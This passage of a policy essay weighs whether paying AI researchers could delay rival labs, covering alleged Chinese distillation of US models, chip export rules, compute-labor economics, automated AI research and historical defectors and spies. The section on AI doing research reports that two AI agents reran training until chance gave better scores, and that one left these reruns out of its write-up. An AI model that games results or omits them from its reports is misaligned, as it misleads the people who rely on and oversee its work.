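In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six had extracted billions of tokens (words and word fragments) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Chinese companies allegedly got around American companies'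 regional blocks through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation was common practice and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm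 commitment.

The ministry was right that learning goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own model. But Moonshot had released Kimi openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

There is less dispute about whether distillation took place than about how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee broadly agreed with the official. So did the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which draws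 on Chinese papers and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. Beren (2026), an AI developer, disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that distilled data gives reasoning training a very useful start but that Chinese laboratories would not suffer much without it.

Anthropic had earlier accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, breaks the total down. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot 3.4 million. Together these came to perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek had about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of the total, which Lambert thinks would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

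Parts of the agencies' account are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much.

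Neither side has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without American outputs, which would settle this. Token volumes indicate effort, but not how much of a model's ability came from those tokens. Everyone involved also has a stake in the answer, since the agencies want support for a crackdown, Beijing wants to avoid one, and Lambert builds open models with similar methods. The technical argument that American outputs play a limited role is still stronger, because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who accused China of industrial-scale theft in April, said the copies lacked the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

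If the limited view is right, ending distillation would slow some companies but not stop them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology firms, which have plenty of their own data.

### Theft and conversation

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets about as much as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Internal documents can be worth more, since they may contain the settings and data recipes that published reports omit. A 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed details of its development work, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that protecting such methods gets less attention than protecting the models. But stolen files leave out tacit knowledge, as Livermore's designers found with the Los Alamos archive.

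Staff at different companies also talk, and job interviews in China already leak technical details. Sometimes it helps just to learn that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their effort there. Epoch AI also reports a rumor that Anthropic rebuilt the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Whether or not that is true, several companies, including DeepSeek, did release reasoning models within months.

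### How long do secrets last?

| Original work | What outsiders had | Who reproduced it | Time after release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes | An outline of the design | A small academic team | 7 months | 80 against 90 on an accuracy score |
| OpenAI's o1 | Almost no details | Several AI companies | Months | Comparable reasoning models |
| R1-Zero's method | DeepSeek's report | Berkeley | Days | One number puzzle |
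| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment | The report | ByteDance and partners | 2 months | 50 against 47 on AIME |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | The report and R1's answers | Hugging Face | 4 months | 53 against 51 on AIME |

These times are short, but they cover only secrets that outsiders are known to have worked out. A method that a laboratory has kept secret for three years would not appear in the table, and outsiders might not know it existed. The times are also measured from the release date. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than its rivals' reproduction times suggest.

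*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states that developers increasingly keep valuable methods unpublished for commercial reasons. According to Interconnects, Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because competitors could train on it. Companies are less consistent about releasing models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and that Meta moved away from open release before saying it would eventually publish versions of its next models. After R1, Baidu opened a model it had planned to keep closed. These examples show that secrecy is growing at some companies, but not how much know-how it protects.

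### What the published record leaves out

Some of the remaining know-how is secret but not tacit. DeepSeek could write down which data it used and in what proportions, and a spy could copy the list. A payment might discourage an employee from selling that list, but so would good computer security.

Judgment is harder to copy. Laboratories use most of their compute on experiments, and someone has to decide which ones to run. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from published papers and American models' answers, they could skip most of that expense. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) similarly argues that in mathematics, as AI makes results easy to produce, people begin to guard their sense of which direction is worth pursuing.

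Even copying another model takes this kind of skill. Training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected to work well. Teams that publish all their work have struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

There is less evidence on very large training jobs. ByteDance's first attempt at DeepSeek's method was unstable with a model of only 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Few people have had the chance to solve problems that appear only at that size, which fits the headhunter's estimate that about 200 people in China could lead such a job. But nobody has tested how a well-funded team without one of those people would do.

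AI researchers also tend to write this kind of skill down. Before March 2025, only a few engineers knew, from their own experience, how to rescue a failing GRPO run. The ByteDance team then published four named techniques for doing it, with a formula for each. Unlike weapons programs, which kept such lessons classified for decades, AI researchers build careers by publishing them.

### What a payment could still hold back

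Paying experts can hold back knowledge only if it isn't already public and nobody can recover it from a model. In DeepSeek's case, payments could not have held back the main method once the report was published, R1's answers once the model was released, or the missing details of GRPO after two months.

A supporter of payments could reply that this remainder matters most at the frontier. Epoch AI's analysis gives that reply some support. Copying and distillation help a laboratory catch up, but it could take the lead only by innovating faster. A laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep advancing during that time. People who know what their laboratory will try next can save a competitor more time than any paper can.

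The reply is convincing for a contest between leading developers but much weaker for third parties. A government that wants AI for surveillance or hacking can download a model a few months behind the best. Only a government that wants to train its own frontier model needs the know-how that remains unpublished, and it would also need an enormous amount of compute.

The know-how that remains secret also keeps changing. A bomb designer's knowledge stayed dangerous for decades, so each year a grant kept him at home protected the same secrets. Paying an AI researcher would protect mostly the methods of the past few months, and the payer would have to keep paying as new ones replaced them. The researcher would also have to agree to keep the methods secret as well as to stay. The post-Soviet funders welcomed contact with foreign colleagues, but an AI researcher who accepted the money and then published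 would have given the knowledge away without breaking a promise to stay. Many researchers couldn't promise secrecy anyway, because their employers decide what to release.

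## Do researchers or chips limit a rival's frontier AI?

How much a payer gains by keeping an expert out of a laboratory depends on what that laboratory lacks. A newly hired expert can start testing ideas within days if the laboratory has plenty of chips, but otherwise has to wait behind colleagues who also have experiments to run. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input whose increase would raise output most. If ten bakers share one small oven, the oven is the binding constraint, and an eleventh baker would add almost no bread.

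### How far people can stand in for chips

Researchers think of a change to a model's design or training, and compute runs the experiments that test it. Good researchers waste fewer experiments, so to some degree they can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off with a standard economic formula:

**research output = (γ × compute^r + (1 − γ) × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

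The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, when each is of limited use without the other. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes compute^γ × labor^(1 − γ).

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 100 units of each input, with equal weights, so its output is 100. Export controls then halve its compute.

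If σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs, and the scarcer one limits output, which falls to 50. If the laboratory then loses a fifth of its researchers, output stays at 50, because half of the researchers already had no chips for their experiments. Chips are the binding constraint, so 20 percent more of them would raise output to 60.

If σ is infinite, output is the average of compute and researchers. Halving compute cuts output from 100 to 75, and then losing a fifth of the researchers cuts it to 65. One more unit of either input adds the same amount, so neither is the limiting input.

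| σ | Output after losing half the compute | Output after also losing a fifth of the researchers | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | None |
| 0.7 | 69 | 63 | 9% |
| 1 | 71 | 63 | 11% |
| 2.58 | 73 | 64 | 12% |
| Infinite | 75 | 65 | 13% |

Unless σ is close to zero, its exact value hardly changes the effect of losing a few researchers, but it matters much more for large changes in their number. If σ is 0.7, a laboratory with 100 units of compute could never raise its output above about 500, however many researchers it added, while at 1 or more there is no such ceiling.

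### What four companies' spending suggests

The 0.7 in the table is an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note, quotes a passage in which Epoch AI used the figure as a comparison because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the staffing, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

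Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. Each 1 percent rise in the price of labor relative to compute went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in compute per employee, which is the 2.58 in the table.

But an experiment may need nearly as much compute as training a frontier model to show what will work in one. If a laboratory's research compute and the compute needed to train its models both grow tenfold, it can run many more small experiments but no more frontier-scale ones. Better algorithms don't change this, because they make experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same proportion. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the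 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more researchers are useless without more chips.

Both estimates are weak. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. The first estimate drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

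Whether researchers or chips are the limit depends on how small a useful experiment can be. Attempts to copy DeepSeek's R1 give mixed evidence. The method worked in Berkeley's tiny number-puzzle experiment but at first ran into serious trouble in ByteDance's much larger one. Small experiments seem to be a good way to show that an idea can work but a poor guide to what will go wrong when a company uses it in a much larger model.

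### Chinese companies' search for chips

China has many AI researchers, as the conference counts show. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, lists people, data and manufacturing capacity among China's strengths and calls compute one of the few scarce inputs that governments can control. American companies hold a large share of the world's compute. China's disadvantage in compute is hard to measure, partly because its companies also use chips they don't own.

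The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In August 2026 a US agency was studying how companies did this legally (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and of using GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). In early November Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

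Later that month the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

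"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, at one data center or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is enough for many small experiments, but probably not for training a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a competitive time. The rule therefore hinders a rival most if research has to happen at frontier scale.

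Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said American companies' defenses against distillation had already delayed the release and that the chip rule could push it into 2027.

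These forecasts date from the rule's first week and come from people who may want it to look harsh. Moonshot's search for chips on another continent is better evidence, because a company with enough chips at home would be unlikely to look that far. But Moonshot may find other sources. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centers inside the United States, and it favored a bill in Congress that would cover both. The US government has also allowed sales of another advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects these sales to help Chinese companies build better frontier models.

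### Getting more from fewer chips

Skilled researchers can reduce the compute needed for a result. DeepSeek chose the training method GRPO for R1 partly to save money, according to its report. GRPO does not need the second model that older methods trained to judge partial answers, which was typically as large as the first. ByteDance's improved version of GRPO then beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, although each step could take more compute because the team discarded questions from which the model learned nothing.

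Z.AI made a larger claim in November 2026, saying that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.4, match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, a few designers achieved what might otherwise have taken far more chips.

Yet Z.AI designed its next model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, evidently to combine its more efficient methods with more compute, as any competitor would. American companies can also adopt an efficient method once it is public, and they have more chips to use it on. Efficiency has kept Chinese companies close to the frontier, but they still need chips.

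The stronger argument that talent is the limit is that China could have plenty of AI researchers but too few senior people who can lead a large training run. Whitfill and Wu's formula counts a new graduate as much as someone who has led one. By one headhunter's estimate, roughly 200 people in China can lead such a run. Suppose a laboratory has ten of them, and each can direct one major project at a time. If three leave, the laboratory can run only seven projects, even if it still has all its chips and hundreds of junior researchers.

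### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the research themselves. Whitfill and Wu model an AI that could fully replace a researcher by adding its work to the human kind:

**research labor = human researchers + (algorithm quality × compute for running AI) ÷ compute needed per AI researcher**

A laboratory with 500 people and enough compute to run AI equivalent to 4,500 more would lose 2 percent of its research labor if 100 people left, compared with 20 percent before automation. A rival with the same staff but a tenth of the compute could run the equivalent of only 450 more people. It would lose 10.5 percent of its research labor if 100 people left, so it would depend much more on its human staff than the first laboratory would. But it would have the equivalent of only 950 researchers in total, against 5,000 in the first laboratory, and no payment to individuals could make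 as much difference as that gap in compute.

Partial automation, by contrast, makes each remaining researcher more important. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly, and every project still needed people for the other 20 percent, the same staff could finish five times as many projects. Losing one of them would then reduce output by five times as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run on tasks it already does, which leaves the human bottleneck in place, from extending it to tasks that only people could do before, which removes the bottleneck.

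Once human researchers are no longer a bottleneck in AI research, most of the remaining bottlenecks are chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five inputs that could limit the research: labor, data, and three kinds of compute (for experiments, for training and for running AI).

Anthropic has published more about its own automation than most companies. In August 2026 it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same document stated this less confidently, giving a central estimate of just under two times and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's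 July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure showed a speedup of 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

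According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below 50 percent because Anthropic would also have bought more compute for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research labor with AI speeds up progress by only 46 percent. To double its progress, a company also has to double its compute for experiments. If this model is right, automation makes chips more valuable even before it replaces any researchers.

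AI still falls well short of people at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one it had never seen. It had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but only 15 percent when compared at equal training times, because it made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

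Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's reruns don't appear in its write-up. A laboratory that used such agents would need experienced people to catch this. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still failed to match its results, which suggests that AI has difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

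An earlier study found a similar gap. Its agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, argues that benchmarks of narrow, easily checked tasks had made full automation look closer than it was. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon also lists the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

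The evidence currently fits partial automation, in which AI has taken over much of the engineering while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. This division of work makes experienced researchers more valuable, but it may not last long. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

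### How much delay could a payment buy?

To delay a Chinese laboratory, a payer would have to recruit its researchers or redirect them to other work. Paying them to stay would not slow the laboratory, because they would keep working there.

By Tadepalli's formula, losing a tenth of its research labor would slow Moonshot's progress by about 6 percent and add about 11 days to the usual six months between its releases. Moonshot expects the loss of its overseas chips to double that interval. To have the same effect, a payer would have to remove about 72 percent of Moonshot's research labor. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula describes progress in software and not release dates, but losing the chips would cause a so much longer delay than losing a tenth of the labor that the comparison would hold even if the estimates were well off. If σ is close to zero and chips are scarce,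 even 11 days is an overestimate.

Removing senior people could do more. In the example laboratory with ten project leaders, losing three would cut output by 30 percent and lengthen a six-month gap between releases to about eight and a half months. Removing 60 of China's roughly 200 training leaders, at $3 million each, would cost $180 million a year. That would be cheap for such a delay, but the delay would last only until their deputies learned the job. Chips also limit this strategy. If the laboratory had compute for only seven large projects, losing three of its ten leaders would not reduce its output.

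Offering compute as payment would work against the payer. In a joint project, it would give Chinese researchers the input they find hardest to get at home.

Whether researchers or chips limit a third country depends on what it already has. A government with few chips would gain little by hiring a Chinese researcher, and American export controls can help keep it short of chips without any payments. A retention program could matter most where a country has already bought thousands of chips but has nobody who has trained a large model, because one experienced recruit could put a whole data center to use.

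## Why do some experts leave for reasons other than money?

A government with idle chips might attract the one experienced recruit it needs with a high enough salary, but some experts move for other reasons. Qian Xuesen, who led China's early missile program, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, who built Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, both had good careers in the West, and neither went home for better pay.

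### Two engineers who went home

Qian was born in Shanghai, earned a doctorate in aeronautics from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1939 and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military gave him the rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket scientists. In 1950 the Army withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he was a communist. A colleague's former wife remembered seeing him at meetings of a Communist-linked group made up largely of Caltech scientists, but Godkin (2020) finds no evidence that these ties extended beyond Pasadena.

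Qian then packed for China. American officials seized his luggage, which contained nothing classified, and detained him for two weeks. They later confined him to Los Angeles County, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. Five years of investigation produced no documentary proof that he was a communist, according to Seton Hall University. In 1955 the United States secretly exchanged him for American prisoners from the Korean War.

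Later official accounts exaggerated what Qian took with him. In a 1998 briefing, the Defense Intelligence Agency said he had worked on the Titan missile and brought its technology to China. Aftergood (2008) points out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* that this is impossible, because the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, the month after Qian left. The Cox committee called him a spy in its 1999 report, but his supporters replied that the report offered no evidence. He did take home twenty years of American training in aerodynamics and rocketry, and experience of how a large research program works.

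China had almost no missile industry when Qian arrived. It had other scientists who had trained abroad, and in the late 1950s the Soviet Union supplied missiles to copy and specialists to explain them. Qian became the first director of China's missile research academy, and his teams developed the country's early missiles and launched a satellite in 1970. China would probably have built missiles without him, but more slowly. His detention may have left some of his technical knowledge out of date, but he could still choose projects and train engineers.

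The United States could probably have kept Qian in 1950 without paying him more, but it would have had to restore his security clearance. Godkin writes that Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1947, though other accounts give 1949 and his wife later said he never applied. He reportedly planned to visit his family in China and then come back. But in 1955 he told a reporter "I have no reason to come back", a remark quoted in RADII's *It's Not Rocket Science, Except When it is*. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to help him, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*. Kimball was a friend of Qian's, though, and nobody knows whether China would have let Qian leave again after a family visit.

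Khan, by contrast, left voluntarily. He was a Pakistani metallurgist who joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help. His employer had him translate German centrifuge documents, which gave him access to the latest designs. At the end of 1975 he took copied designs and the names of parts suppliers to Pakistan and stayed there.

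Pakistan already had a weapons program, trained physicists and a small enrichment project. It lacked a proven design and a list of suppliers. Even after it had both, its engineers needed years to make the centrifuges work reliably, and Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998.

A higher Dutch salary probably wouldn't have kept Khan from helping Pakistan. He had a comfortable life in the Netherlands, and he said that Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 and India's nuclear test had persuaded him to act. Securing the centrifuge designs would have done more to stop him than a raise. Money seems to have mattered to him later. From the late 1980s he ran the supply network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. Someone who first shares knowledge out of patriotism may later sell it for profit, so anyone paying experts not to share what they know can't assume their motives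 will stay the same.

Both men fit Carrigan's pattern of experts who trained abroad and then went home. A researcher could likewise enter a joint AI project in good faith and only later decide to leave with the experience.

### Secrets given away

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on what they knew without moving to another country. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, began giving information to the Soviet Union in 1941. He reached Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British mission, so he gained access to American bomb secrets through a joint project between allies. He turned down $1,500 from his courier. Hall, a physicist from New York, was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944. He later said he had feared what might happen if the United States alone had the bomb.

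The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb that Fuchs had described. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

A retention program would not have stopped either of them from spying. They were neither poor nor out of work, and they stayed in their jobs while they spied. A grant that required them to remain at Los Alamos would have paid them to keep their access to secrets.

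Hall's reasoning could easily recur in AI, since Goldstein and Salib's plan for a joint laboratory rests on a similar fear. A researcher who shared it might leak a method and regard this as a service to humanity. Extra pay would not address that fear, but a credible plan to prevent one country from dominating the others might.

### What counts of spies show

A popular summary of spies' motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it to the memoirs of a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. MICE is a useful checklist, but it doesn't indicate how common each motive is.

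A US Defense Department research center counted the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, grouping the offenders by when they began (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*). The motives include "divided loyalties", which means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation", which means trying to please someone, such as a lover or a handler.

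| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Money played some part | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| More than one motive | 35% | 54% | 67% |

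Money is the most common main motive in all three periods. But in the latest group only seven of the 67 people spied for money alone, and 30 had no recorded financial motive. Sixty-eight percent received no payment. Coercion has almost disappeared, partly because the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe and because blackmail over homosexuality became much less effective.

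The counts include only people whom the authorities identified, and coders worked from public records that often repeat the spies' own excuses. The latest group also covers a wider range of offenses than the earlier ones. Traditional espionage fell from about 95 percent of cases before 1990 to 78 percent afterwards, because the authorities increasingly treated leaks, export violations and theft of trade secrets as espionage too. Some of the fall in money as a motive may therefore come from counting different offenses. Taylor and Snow (2010), in an article on Americans who committed treason, thought money and disgruntlement were becoming more important and ideology less so, but Herbig's latest figures do not support them on money or ideology.

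A spy who asks for cash may also want status or approval. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, explained years later that the money "said Rick Ames was not a failure". Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secrets to a businessman who took him to Las Vegas, covered his gambling and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. The businessman told him the information was for Taiwan, but it went to Beijing. Bergersen wanted money, a friend's approval and a more impressive career.

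These findings apply best to an AI researcher who might steal files or sell secrets. They are a poor guide to ordinary career moves, because a spy has to accept the risk of prison and someone who takes a job abroad usually doesn't.

### Why AI researchers went back to China

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some Americans blamed US immigration policy for losing him. His doctoral adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, described this as confusion. *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) reports that Yang had several opportunities at American companies but was "quite determined to go back and build a start-up". He told Salakhutdinov he would regret it for the rest of his life if he never tried.

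Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) adds that Yang thought large companies were too slow to turn research into products, and that Apple tried to recruit him, including for a position in its China operation. Two of his co-founders at Moonshot were friends from his student days in Beijing. Sheehan and Zhuang write that he returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, but his first Chinese start-up was already working with Huawei by 2021.

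A higher salary would not have given Yang what he wanted. To compete in 2019, an American payer would have had to offer him money to start a company, a visa that let him run it and perhaps visas for his friends. Today it would be too late, since he owns about 52 percent of Moonshot's domestic entity and investors value the company at $50 billion. In the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, three of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States founded companies, compared with two of the ten who went to China. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but a work visa tied to an employer makes it harder to leave a job and start a company.

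Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher and a professor at UCLA since 2006, left in 2020 to direct a new institute for general AI in Beijing. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an article thanking Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home spread widely on Chinese social media. Zhu's own explanation has more to do with research. He has said that Beijing offered him resources he could never have had in the United States. He doubts that ever more data and compute are the best route to general AI. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2025 interview in which he urged China to try other routes, such as modeling human cognition. An American company could have paid him more, but it probably would not have hired him to lead an institute built around that view.

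Other returnees talk about the work. Guo-Jun Qi, who joined Westlake University in Hangzhou after a decade in the United States, said he liked its "free-spirited atmosphere" and wanted to pursue something he truly cared about, according to Ling's *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) mentions a lack of funding and of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. One of the ten, the chip scientist Jiang Jianfeng, called going home a "natural choice". That could mean patriotism or family, but he had also become a doctoral supervisor within 18 months of finishing his PhD, a step that usually takes eight to ten years. Another, the Nobel-winning chemist Omar Yaghi, joined Tsinghua University to lead an AI-driven research center. He was born in Jordan, so national feeling can't explain his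 move.

These are public statements by people starting new jobs, so they probably flatter the new employer and leave out disappointments. They also come only from people famous enough to make the news. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes students who had not yet decided whether to stay in the US. One at the University of Texas worried about what Trump would do about visas. One at Princeton was considering a job at ByteDance because "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too". A third, who worked on sensors with military uses, felt the atmosphere had become tense but was still considering applying for permanent residency and joining an American defense company.

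The Princeton student's reason is fairly new. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China offered few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI, so going home meant giving up some of the most interesting work. Now researchers can do that work at home, without having to use a second language.

Patriotism is less prominent in these accounts than in Qian's or Khan's, although people may avoid mentioning it to American reporters. Higher pay cannot be the general explanation either, since ordinary researchers seem to earn much less at large Chinese companies than at leading American ones. The best-known returnees could earn far more than an ordinary salary, but half of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's group became professors, who presumably earn much less than they could have at an American AI company.

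### What suspicion does

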